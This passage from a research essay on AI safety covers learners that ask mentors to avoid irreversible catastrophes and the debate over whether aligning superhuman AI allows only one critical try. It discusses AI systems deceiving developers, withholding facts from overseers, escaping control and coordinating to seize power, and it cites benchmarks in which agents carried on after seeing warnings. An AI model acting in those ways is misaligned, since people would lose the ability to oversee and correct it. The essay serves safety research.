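of what an aligned system, one that always did what people want, would achieve. The O means "at most some fixed multiple of".

Suppose an AI decides on refunds, its worst decision costs the company $100, and retraining takes effect after ten decisions. If the fixed multiple is 1, the AI may lose 100 × 10 × 100 = $100,000 over 10,000 decisions, or $10 per decision. Over a million decisions it may lose $1 million, or only $1 per decision.

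Good average behavior is enough here because the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision. This holds because U_t assumes good conduct at every later step, so the value left after one decision is the value available before the next. If customers start to send a new kind of claim, the AI may handle it badly for a while. The company then retrains it on those cases, and the few mistakes in between do little harm, so nobody has to foresee the new claims. Mathematicians have proved that a standard training method achieves the √T bound for simple learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano gives only an informal argument that something similar should hold.

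The bound becomes useless if one decision can destroy everything. Suppose the company is worth $10 million and a single decision could bankrupt it. Then ρ is $10 million, and with a delay of ten the permitted loss is $100 million after the first decision, so an AI could bankrupt the company on its first day and stay well within the bound. Christiano's setting therefore requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, which people may or may not be able to ensure.

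He also warned that many low-stakes decisions can add up to disaster. Suppose each decision moves 0.01% of people's remaining influence to AI systems. After 10,000 decisions, people would have 37% of their original influence left. They could train the AI to stop if they saw the loss in each decision, but seeing it requires understanding what the AI is doing. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen this way, without any single decision looking dangerous.

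### Two doors

Suppose a learner must go through one of two doors. One leads to a good income forever and the other kills it, and the learner doesn't know which is which. If it picks the left door with probability p, it dies with probability p when the left door is fatal and 1 − p when the right door is. These probabilities add up to one, so whatever the learner's policy, it dies with probability at least one half in at least one of the two cases.

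Greater intelligence would not help, because the learner has no evidence to reason from. For at least one arrangement of the doors, its chance of surviving ten such choices in a row is at most one in 1,024.

Kosoy gives an equivalent example. A learner earns a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns nothing from then on. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. If a learner doesn't know which world it is in, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them. Learners that keep experimenting at random do worse. If a learner tries a random action in 1% of rounds, and one action in ten is fatal, it has less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 rounds.

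To do better, the learner needs information from somewhere other than trying the doors. Kosoy provides an advisor who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. When the advisor goes through the left door, the learner knows that the left door is safe. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It acts alone only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its total regret grows 1,000 times, but the limit on how often it asks the advisor grows only about ten times. It can also end up doing much better than the advisor.

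### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner whose only aim is to survive. In each round it faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Its payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving every round. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving every round minus its own. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

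The learner can apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. If it copies what the mentor did in a situation a distance d away, the added risk is at most L × d, where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this help, a learner in general either keeps asking the mentor at a rate that doesn't fall to zero or, in the worst case, is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe.

Their proof places every situation on a line and divides the line into many sections. Each section has its own safe action, and learning it reveals nothing about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. If the line has length 1 and L is also 1, a wrong guess has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the learner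 makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving is one in 77,000. The mentor, who knows the safe action in every section, is certain to survive.

Real mentors are rarely this unpredictable. Plaut and colleagues also proved that regret and the rate of asking can both fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes do little harm. Their learner follows its best guess at the mentor's policy and checks it with occasional random questions. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. The random questions make wrong guesses rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each one does.

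The learner becomes about as safe as its mentor, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. If nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut and colleagues suggest it may be better not to use AI for that purpose.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to learners that must also earn rewards. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place, so a learner that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing as well as possible from inside it. They found that the same method works unchanged. It guards against every kind of catastrophe that fits the similarity assumption, including reaching states the mentor would have avoided, so the learner stays close to the mentor's path.

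The number of questions is a serious practical problem. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of the first million rounds spent asking | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 |
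| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the learner some data at the start could reduce them a lot. They also say the method isn't ready for practical use.

A mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaced the mentor with an option to do nothing, which they assumed is always safe and earns nothing. A learner that acts only in situations fairly close to ones it already handles well can still bring its average regret down to zero, as long as the situations keep coming from the same source. But if every situation is far from familiar ones, no learner can guarantee this, because it can't tell a world where acting is fine from one where acting is disastrous. In practice, doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when a surgeon stops halfway through an operation.

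Yu and Heidt's method, published in October 2026, eventually finds the best long-run policy even in worlds with traps, without a mentor or a safe way to do nothing. But the learner has to know beforehand which states can lead to which others, and it may need data from several runs, since a single run can get stuck. The method therefore suits an engineer with a good simulator better than a learner that gets only one run.

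### Whether superhuman AI would meet the conditions

All the results on asking for help depend on a mentor who acts safely. The mentor doesn't always have to recognise danger, which helps people who want to oversee something smarter than they are. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person who couldn't see that a series of actions was very dangerous may still never take it, because it is too complicated and unfamiliar. They designed an agent that leaves all its exploring to such a mentor and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

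But this protection works by keeping the AI close to what people would do. Kosoy's learner can surpass its advisor only if the advisor sometimes takes the best action. If a chemist would choose the best molecule once in a million tries, the learner would have to watch about a million choices to see it once. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as its mentor, but people would build a superhuman AI to do better than that. If people instead let the AI propose its own actions and approved the safe ones, they would have to recognise the dangerous ones.

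The learner also has to know when a situation is unfamiliar. The 2025 proof assumes that it can measure this perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major limitation because nobody knows how to build such a detector. Current AI agents often miss much simpler reasons to stop or ask:

- Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed necessary details from 300 programming and database tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. With all the details, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.
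- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a small change means that it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Several models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.
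- *PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers newer models. On tasks that involved finding information, where users often left out a requirement, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 asked 12% of the time. No other model asked more than 5% of the time. Across all the tasks and models, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out.

Most of these tests are about what a user wants, and failing to ask usually leads to a wrong answer or a wasted afternoon, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI would notice that it was about to do something irreversible on a large scale. Training can improve a model's questions. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better ones, it solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on. But Liu and colleagues found that models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better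 at knowing when to stop, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

An AI can notice a reason to stop and carry on anyway. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the warning appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning. This can't happen in the proofs, because the rule for asking is part of the program and the learner has no competing goal. Developers have to train today's AI models to ask, which gives less certainty that they will. An AI that wanted power might recognise an unfamiliar opportunity to gain it and keep quiet for that reason, even if it had asked all the right questions during training.

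Even an AI that asked for help could mislead its mentor. The mentor in the proofs responds to the learner's actual situation, but people advising a superhuman AI might have to rely on the AI's description of its situation. The AI could leave out a fact that would have made them refuse.

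## Whether there must be one decisive try

An AI that misleads its mentor about a refund does limited harm, and people can find out and retrain it. According to P4, a sufficiently capable AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to correct it. If so, people will at some point depend on such a system for the first time, and they will be able to learn from the outcome only if it is good. People in AI safety call this a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. They disagree about how much people can learn beforehand and whether a critical try has to happen at all.

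### Tests that are safe because little is at stake

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that people can learn a lot from AI systems too weak to kill everyone, but that the lessons have to carry over to a system that could, because nobody can run that system, see whether it kills its operators, and then adjust it. He doesn't consider the problem impossible. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, and that with a textbook from the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

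He gave several reasons to expect the lessons to carry over badly. A more capable system has options that its predecessors never had to turn down. Some problems may also appear only above a certain level of ability. For example, a system has to be fairly capable before it can deliberately look better behaved than it is. Yudkowsky guessed, for want of better information, that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after AI systems had begun to deceive their developers in this way.

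He also thinks people face a deadline. He estimated that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A developer that kept its own AI weak would not stop them.

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), partly to correct critics who had taken him to mean that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing. He replied that people can learn a great deal from rehearsals and still not learn enough. With AI, the final step differs from every rehearsal because people could survive the rehearsals. An AI that reasons correctly will know that it can't beat humanity yet, so its good conduct is weak evidence of how it would act once it could, just as repaying a ten-dollar loan is weak evidence that a borrower would repay a much larger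 one.

### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky illustrates this with three historical failures, including that of NASA's Viking 1 lander. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected it to need fixes, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery from running too low, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a correction. A company that updates the software it uses to monitor an AI runs a similar risk, because a mistake in the update could hide the next mistake.

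NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but none of those tests reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

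The third example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began to build along its borders in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. The forts left a gap at the wooded Ardennes because French commanders expected an invading army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through. In May 1940 German forces got through before the French could respond, and France fell within six weeks. The German divisions arrived one after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between the first division and the second. Yudkowsky uses this example to answer people who take comfort in the idea that AI will advance gradually, since a gradual process can still move too fast for people to correct it.

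None of the three failures was final for everyone, though each was final for some people. In 1996 NASA launched another spacecraft to Mars with copies of most of the lost instruments. France recovered with the help of its allies. Yudkowsky acknowledges that losing a probe did not end humanity's chances. His examples are therefore evidence that careful people can fail on a first try, but not that such a failure with AI would be unrecoverable. France's recovery offers little reassurance about AI, though, because an AI able to disempower all of humanity would leave no human allies strong enough to help.

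Some of his readers disputed the history. One, drawing on the military historian Bret Devereaux, argued that the forts did their job, which was to push any German attack into Belgium, where the French army would meet it in one great battle. On this account, the plan failed because the army lost that battle. This hardly affects Yudkowsky's point, since France still had no chance to revise the plan.

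His choice of examples is a bigger weakness, because three failures are little evidence of how often first tries fail. A former aerospace engineer in the online discussion gave figures for cubesats, very small satellites that universities often build. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or stopped working within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, partly because beginners could buy parts that had already flown. A 50% failure rate would be terrible odds for humanity, but it is far from certain failure.

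### When a critical try is worth worrying about

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that critical tries are extremely common. When he sips from a new bottle of water, he assumes it doesn't contain a deadly poison. If he is wrong, he will never learn from the mistake. He drinks anyway, because poison is so unlikely. The same goes for a small experiment near a supervolcano that has a negligible chance of setting off an eruption.

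A critical try is therefore worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. P4 doesn't establish that likelihood, which Yudkowsky supports with separate arguments about how hard it is to make AI share people's goals.

Carlsmith adds that people sometimes succeed at very difficult things, such as landing on the moon, on the first attempt. They usually do it by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. In his view, a core part of the worry about AI is that people may not be able to practise this way, for instance because the AI would work against their attempts to learn about it.

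He also separates what people know from what is true. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is only pretending to share their goals. Their usual training may never produce such systems, in which case they were safe all along. But they don't know that, and a 10% chance of losing everything would still be a very good reason not to go ahead.

### How much carries over

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that AI systems could abruptly disempower them. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he disputes that people can learn little beforehand. Researchers already have small-scale models of how alignment fails, and standards they can't yet meet for understanding the inside of a network. These give them problems to work on and some way to tell whether they're progressing.

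He expects later systems to resemble earlier ones more than Yudkowsky does. Developers keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase, so they never have to apply a method that worked on a weak system directly to an enormously stronger one. An AI would also find it hard to conceal its full abilities during training, because training favors systems that do impressive things. Before anyone builds an AI that could design a revolutionary weapon, people will have seen one that could design something slightly less impressive. AI that speeds up research in general should also speed up research on safety.

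Christiano thinks people can study deception in advance too. He grants that they won't notice certain other problems if they fail to solve it, but says they would lose in that case anyway. Once they solve it, they can study whatever it was hiding. He concludes that the order in which problems appear has little effect on the overall chance of success. His argument works if people solve deception while AI systems are still weak enough to study safely. If they solve it only just in time, they will meet the remaining problems for the first time in a system that could defeat them.

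The AI safety researcher Sam Marks suggested in 2022 that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Developers would catch some clumsy attempts and could learn from them. The deterrence formula for coups gives a reason to expect such early attempts. An AI with a 10% chance of seizing power holds back only if it would lose more by failing than a ninth of what it would gain by succeeding. If it expects its developers to replace it within months with a system that has different goals, it has little to lose by failing. But an AI that expects its successors to share its goals can wait and leave the attempt to them.

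In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Marks restated that he expects a series of rounds. At each level of AI ability there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and people can lower it considerably by using weaker AI systems to prepare, for example by doing safety research or strengthening the world's defences. The rounds end when a catastrophe happens or when people hand over to AI that can manage the rest safely. Several people in the discussion concluded that the real dispute is about how much carries over from one round to the next.

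The chance of getting through several critical tries depends heavily on how much the lessons from weaker systems reduce the risk of each one. Suppose people face three critical tries, each with a 50% chance of failing without preparation. If the lessons remove 90% of that risk, each try has a 5% chance of failing, and people have about an 86% chance of getting through all three. If the lessons remove only 20% of the risk, that chance is about 22%. People who disagree about how much risk the lessons remove can still agree that experiments are valuable and that there will be critical tries.

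Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks that whether something counts as a first try is a matter of degree. If ten identical capsules have already carried astronauts to a space station and back, the eleventh flight is hardly a first try. He expects the decisive step with AI to be much closer to a true first try, because the system may have been trained in a new way and may be able to tell that it is now running a company's whole research program rather than taking a test. Even an honest system might change its mind after long discussions with thousands of copies of itself.

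Kokotajlo would give people a two in three chance of success if the only difficulties were having one critical try and their usual optimism. If two independent tries with those odds both had to succeed, the chance of failure would be 56%. After allowing for secrecy, competition and how little anyone understands about AI, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies carry on with their present plans. These figures are judgments, and the people he disagrees with would start from different ones.

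Yudkowsky considers it absurd to suppose that the step to superhuman AI will change less than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. NASA's engineers understood conditions in space far better than anyone understands what happens inside an AI model, and an AI, unlike a valve, could behave well on purpose during a test. This is a good reason to expect lessons from weaker systems to carry over less than test results do in most engineering. Marks fairly objects that Yudkowsky has not engaged enough with the most plausible ways in which work on weaker systems could help. The three historical examples can't settle whether it would, because they don't show how similar successive AI systems will be.

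One reader who mostly sided with Yudkowsky argued that someone who fears an atomic bomb will set fire to the air learns little from first testing one with a tenth of the power. Small steps reduce a risk only if something visibly goes wrong before the disaster. For AI, the clumsy deception that Marks predicts could be that warning sign, if it comes before the disaster.

### Whether the AI gets only one try too

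Another reader asked whether an AI that tried to seize power would face the same problem. It could not rehearse the attempt either, and people who caught it might shut it down for good. Germany's plan for 1940 also had to work the first time. If both sides have only one try, one of them has to succeed, so we can't tell who will lose a contest just from knowing that it happens once.

A single contest can help the weaker side. A chess player who wins 30% of games against a stronger opponent, with no draws, has a 30% chance of winning a single game but only about a 16% chance of winning a best-of-five match. For the same reason, people might prefer one confrontation with a somewhat more capable AI to a long struggle.

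But the AI might not be limited to one try. If an attempt failed without anyone noticing, it could try again, whereas people could not recover from a single loss. With five tries and a 30% chance of success on each, it would have about an 83% chance of winning at least once. People could also lose without the AI winning, for instance if it released a disease and then failed to keep its own computers running. A vastly more capable AI may face little risk of failing even with only one try. One reader compared this to a person having to win a single game of chess against a baby.

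The objection is therefore strongest for AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. Such a system might have to take a serious risk to gain power, and people can increase that risk by watching it closely. A failed attempt would help people only if they took it seriously. If companies just patched each failed attempt as an ordinary security problem, later systems could learn from the failures too.

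### Four kinds of decisive advantage

P4 refers to "some AI, or some set of AIs", and the difference between the two matters for prevention. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

| Kind | Who could disempower humanity | What a disaster would require | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | That agent tries | Avoidable in principle if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each agent |
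| Coordination | A set of agents that can work together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | All of them do so within that period | Harder still, because preventing them from communicating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | All of them do so over that period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and respond |

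Carlsmith tends to count copies of a model as one agent if they work towards the same goals in the world. A million such copies could therefore hold a unilateral advantage.

Preventing a unilateral advantage can help create a coordination advantage. People may need a superhuman AI to defend their computers against a superhuman hacker, and another AI to supervise an AI whose work they can't follow. As they add these guards, more of the world's power passes through AI systems, and the guards might be able to do together what none could do alone. Carlsmith notes that this doesn't follow automatically, because the guards might be unable to plan together if people monitor all the channels they use to communicate. People could also rely more on tools that aren't agents, or on defences they can check themselves. Still, he thinks some set of AI agents will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually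 if development continues.

AI agents can also seek power at the same time without agreeing to do so. As in Christiano's scenario, a war or a natural disaster could prompt many of them at once. One agent's visible attempt could also prompt others to join in, perhaps because they expected a share of the gains.

The difference between the short-term and long-term kinds depends on how quickly people can respond. Suppose AI agents escape from their developers' control independently of one another, twice a year on average. If people need a week to contain each one, the chance that another escapes in the meantime is about 4%. If they need six months, the chance is about 63%.

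P4 is true if AI gains an advantage of any of these kinds. The decisive try therefore doesn't have to be a single moment with a single system, and Carlsmith warns that people may not know when it is happening. There may also be several decisive tries, since people who get through the first may build something more powerful. However, a disaster of the second, third or fourth kind requires many agents to go wrong together. That would be unlikely if their failures were independent, but models from different companies already tend to make the same mistakes.

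### Ways to keep failures survivable

Kokotajlo mentions two ways to avoid a first critical try. People can make the try less of a first by testing AI beforehand in conditions it can't tell from real ones. Or they can make the try less critical, so that they can still respond if it fails. Most proposals combine the two.

Carlsmith wants people to make sure that no single AI could ever defeat everyone else. Well-behaved AI systems could help by taking opportunities before a hostile one does, as Christiano suggests. For example, if they repair most software flaws, an escaped AI will have fewer computers to break into. Yudkowsky replies that relying on AI systems to restrain one another doesn't remove the critical try, because there is still no second chance if the arrangement fails. He also expects sufficiently intelligent systems to make a deal that excludes people. A balance of power among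 AI systems could make failure less likely, but people would still have to get that balance right.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a way to catch failures early, in systems roughly as capable as human experts. Developers train a model and then examine it with several largely independent methods, such as looking for warning signs inside the network and trying to provoke bad behavior. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after its release. No single method is reliable enough, but the essay argues that half a dozen good ones should catch any dangerous misalignment in such early systems.

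The essay also explains how this process can undermine itself. Each time developers reject a model and train another, they give a misaligned model another chance to slip through. Suppose the tests catch 99% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one, and the company keeps training new models until one passes:

| Share of training runs that produce an aligned model | Average number of runs until a model passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
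|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |

The tests are equally good in every row, but they give much less assurance when alignment is hard. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. The table assumes that each run is a fresh draw. Real developers would try to fix the cause after each failure, which should raise the share of aligned models. But if they fixed only the symptom the test detected, later models would pass more often without being any safer.

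Anthropic expects the strategy to work only up to a point. The strategy depends on developers being able to detect misalignment and correct it with existing training methods, and both are likely to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman. The company hopes that by then earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one reader suggested that handing this research to AI could itself be the first critical try, because people would have to trust the results. Yudkowsky allowed that a large group of AI "geniuses" would count as a victory if it could stabilise the world and recognise when it did not know how to make the next system safe, but he doubted that such a group would necessarily be wise enough.

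Other proposals would strengthen society rather than change the AI systems. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should centre AI policy on resilience, because it helps against whichever risks turn out to be real. They would place many defences where an attack would land. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a thief, but an email filter may be able to block the thief's message. They also warned that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

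This approach extends to larger dangers. In 2022 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emailed DNA sequences to a laboratory supplier and paid an unsuspecting person to mix the products into something deadly. A supplier that checked its orders and customers could block that route. But Yudkowsky meant the scenario as the least a superhuman AI could do, and he expects such an AI to find better ways. Resilience can't protect people from an AI that already has a decisive strategic advantage, but it can make that advantage harder to gain, so that an AI would have to be more capable before a try became critical.

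The main objection is that the defences may depend on AI too. A bank facing attacks at machine speed will probably use AI to detect them, and if the attacking and defending systems share a flaw or a goal, the bank loses its protection during an attack. Stockpiles of food and manual controls for power stations don't have this problem, but they are slow and expensive, and competition may push companies to drop them. A government could at least find out which essential services would stop if it had to switch off every AI system for a week. If most would, its defences against AI are weaker than they look.

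### Evidence that should change people's minds

The two sides expect different things from AI systems that people can still survive, so some of the dispute can be tested. Developers could take a safety method that works on current models, write down how well they expect it to work on a much more capable generation, and then check. If such predictions held through several large increases in ability, people who share Yudkowsky's view should become more confident that safety methods will carry over to more capable systems. If methods kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen, Christiano and Marks should become less confident of this. Yudkowsky could still object that none of those models had a real chance to seize power. But he should find it harder to dismiss a method that reads a model's goals directly and reliably exposes models that other researchers have secretly trained to deceive.

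Clumsy attempts to gain power would support Marks's prediction that AIs will deceive badly before they deceive well. The hacking incidents of 2026 weren't such attempts, because Anthropic found that the models were still trying to complete their assigned exercises. If developers did catch a model trying to gain power, the results of trying to train the behavior away would matter more than the attempt itself. If the behavior stayed away in later models, even when they had strong reason to think nobody was watching, that would support Christiano and Marks. If it came back in a form that was harder to detect, developers would have had a warning but still wouldn't know how to fix the problem.

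Finding no attempts at all should move neither side much, since an AI that is waiting for a better chance makes none either.

How companies respond to warnings is also evidence, because Christiano himself thinks that the critical try makes the institutional problem much harder. Kokotajlo describes several war games in which AI systems told their company's chief executive that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The players in that role overruled them because a rival might get ahead. Pessimists would have some reason to reconsider if a real company received such a warning and stopped for months while its competitors continued. If companies repeatedly received clear warnings and carried on, even people who expect many lessons from weaker systems to apply to stronger ones should become more worried, because the companies would not be using those lessons.
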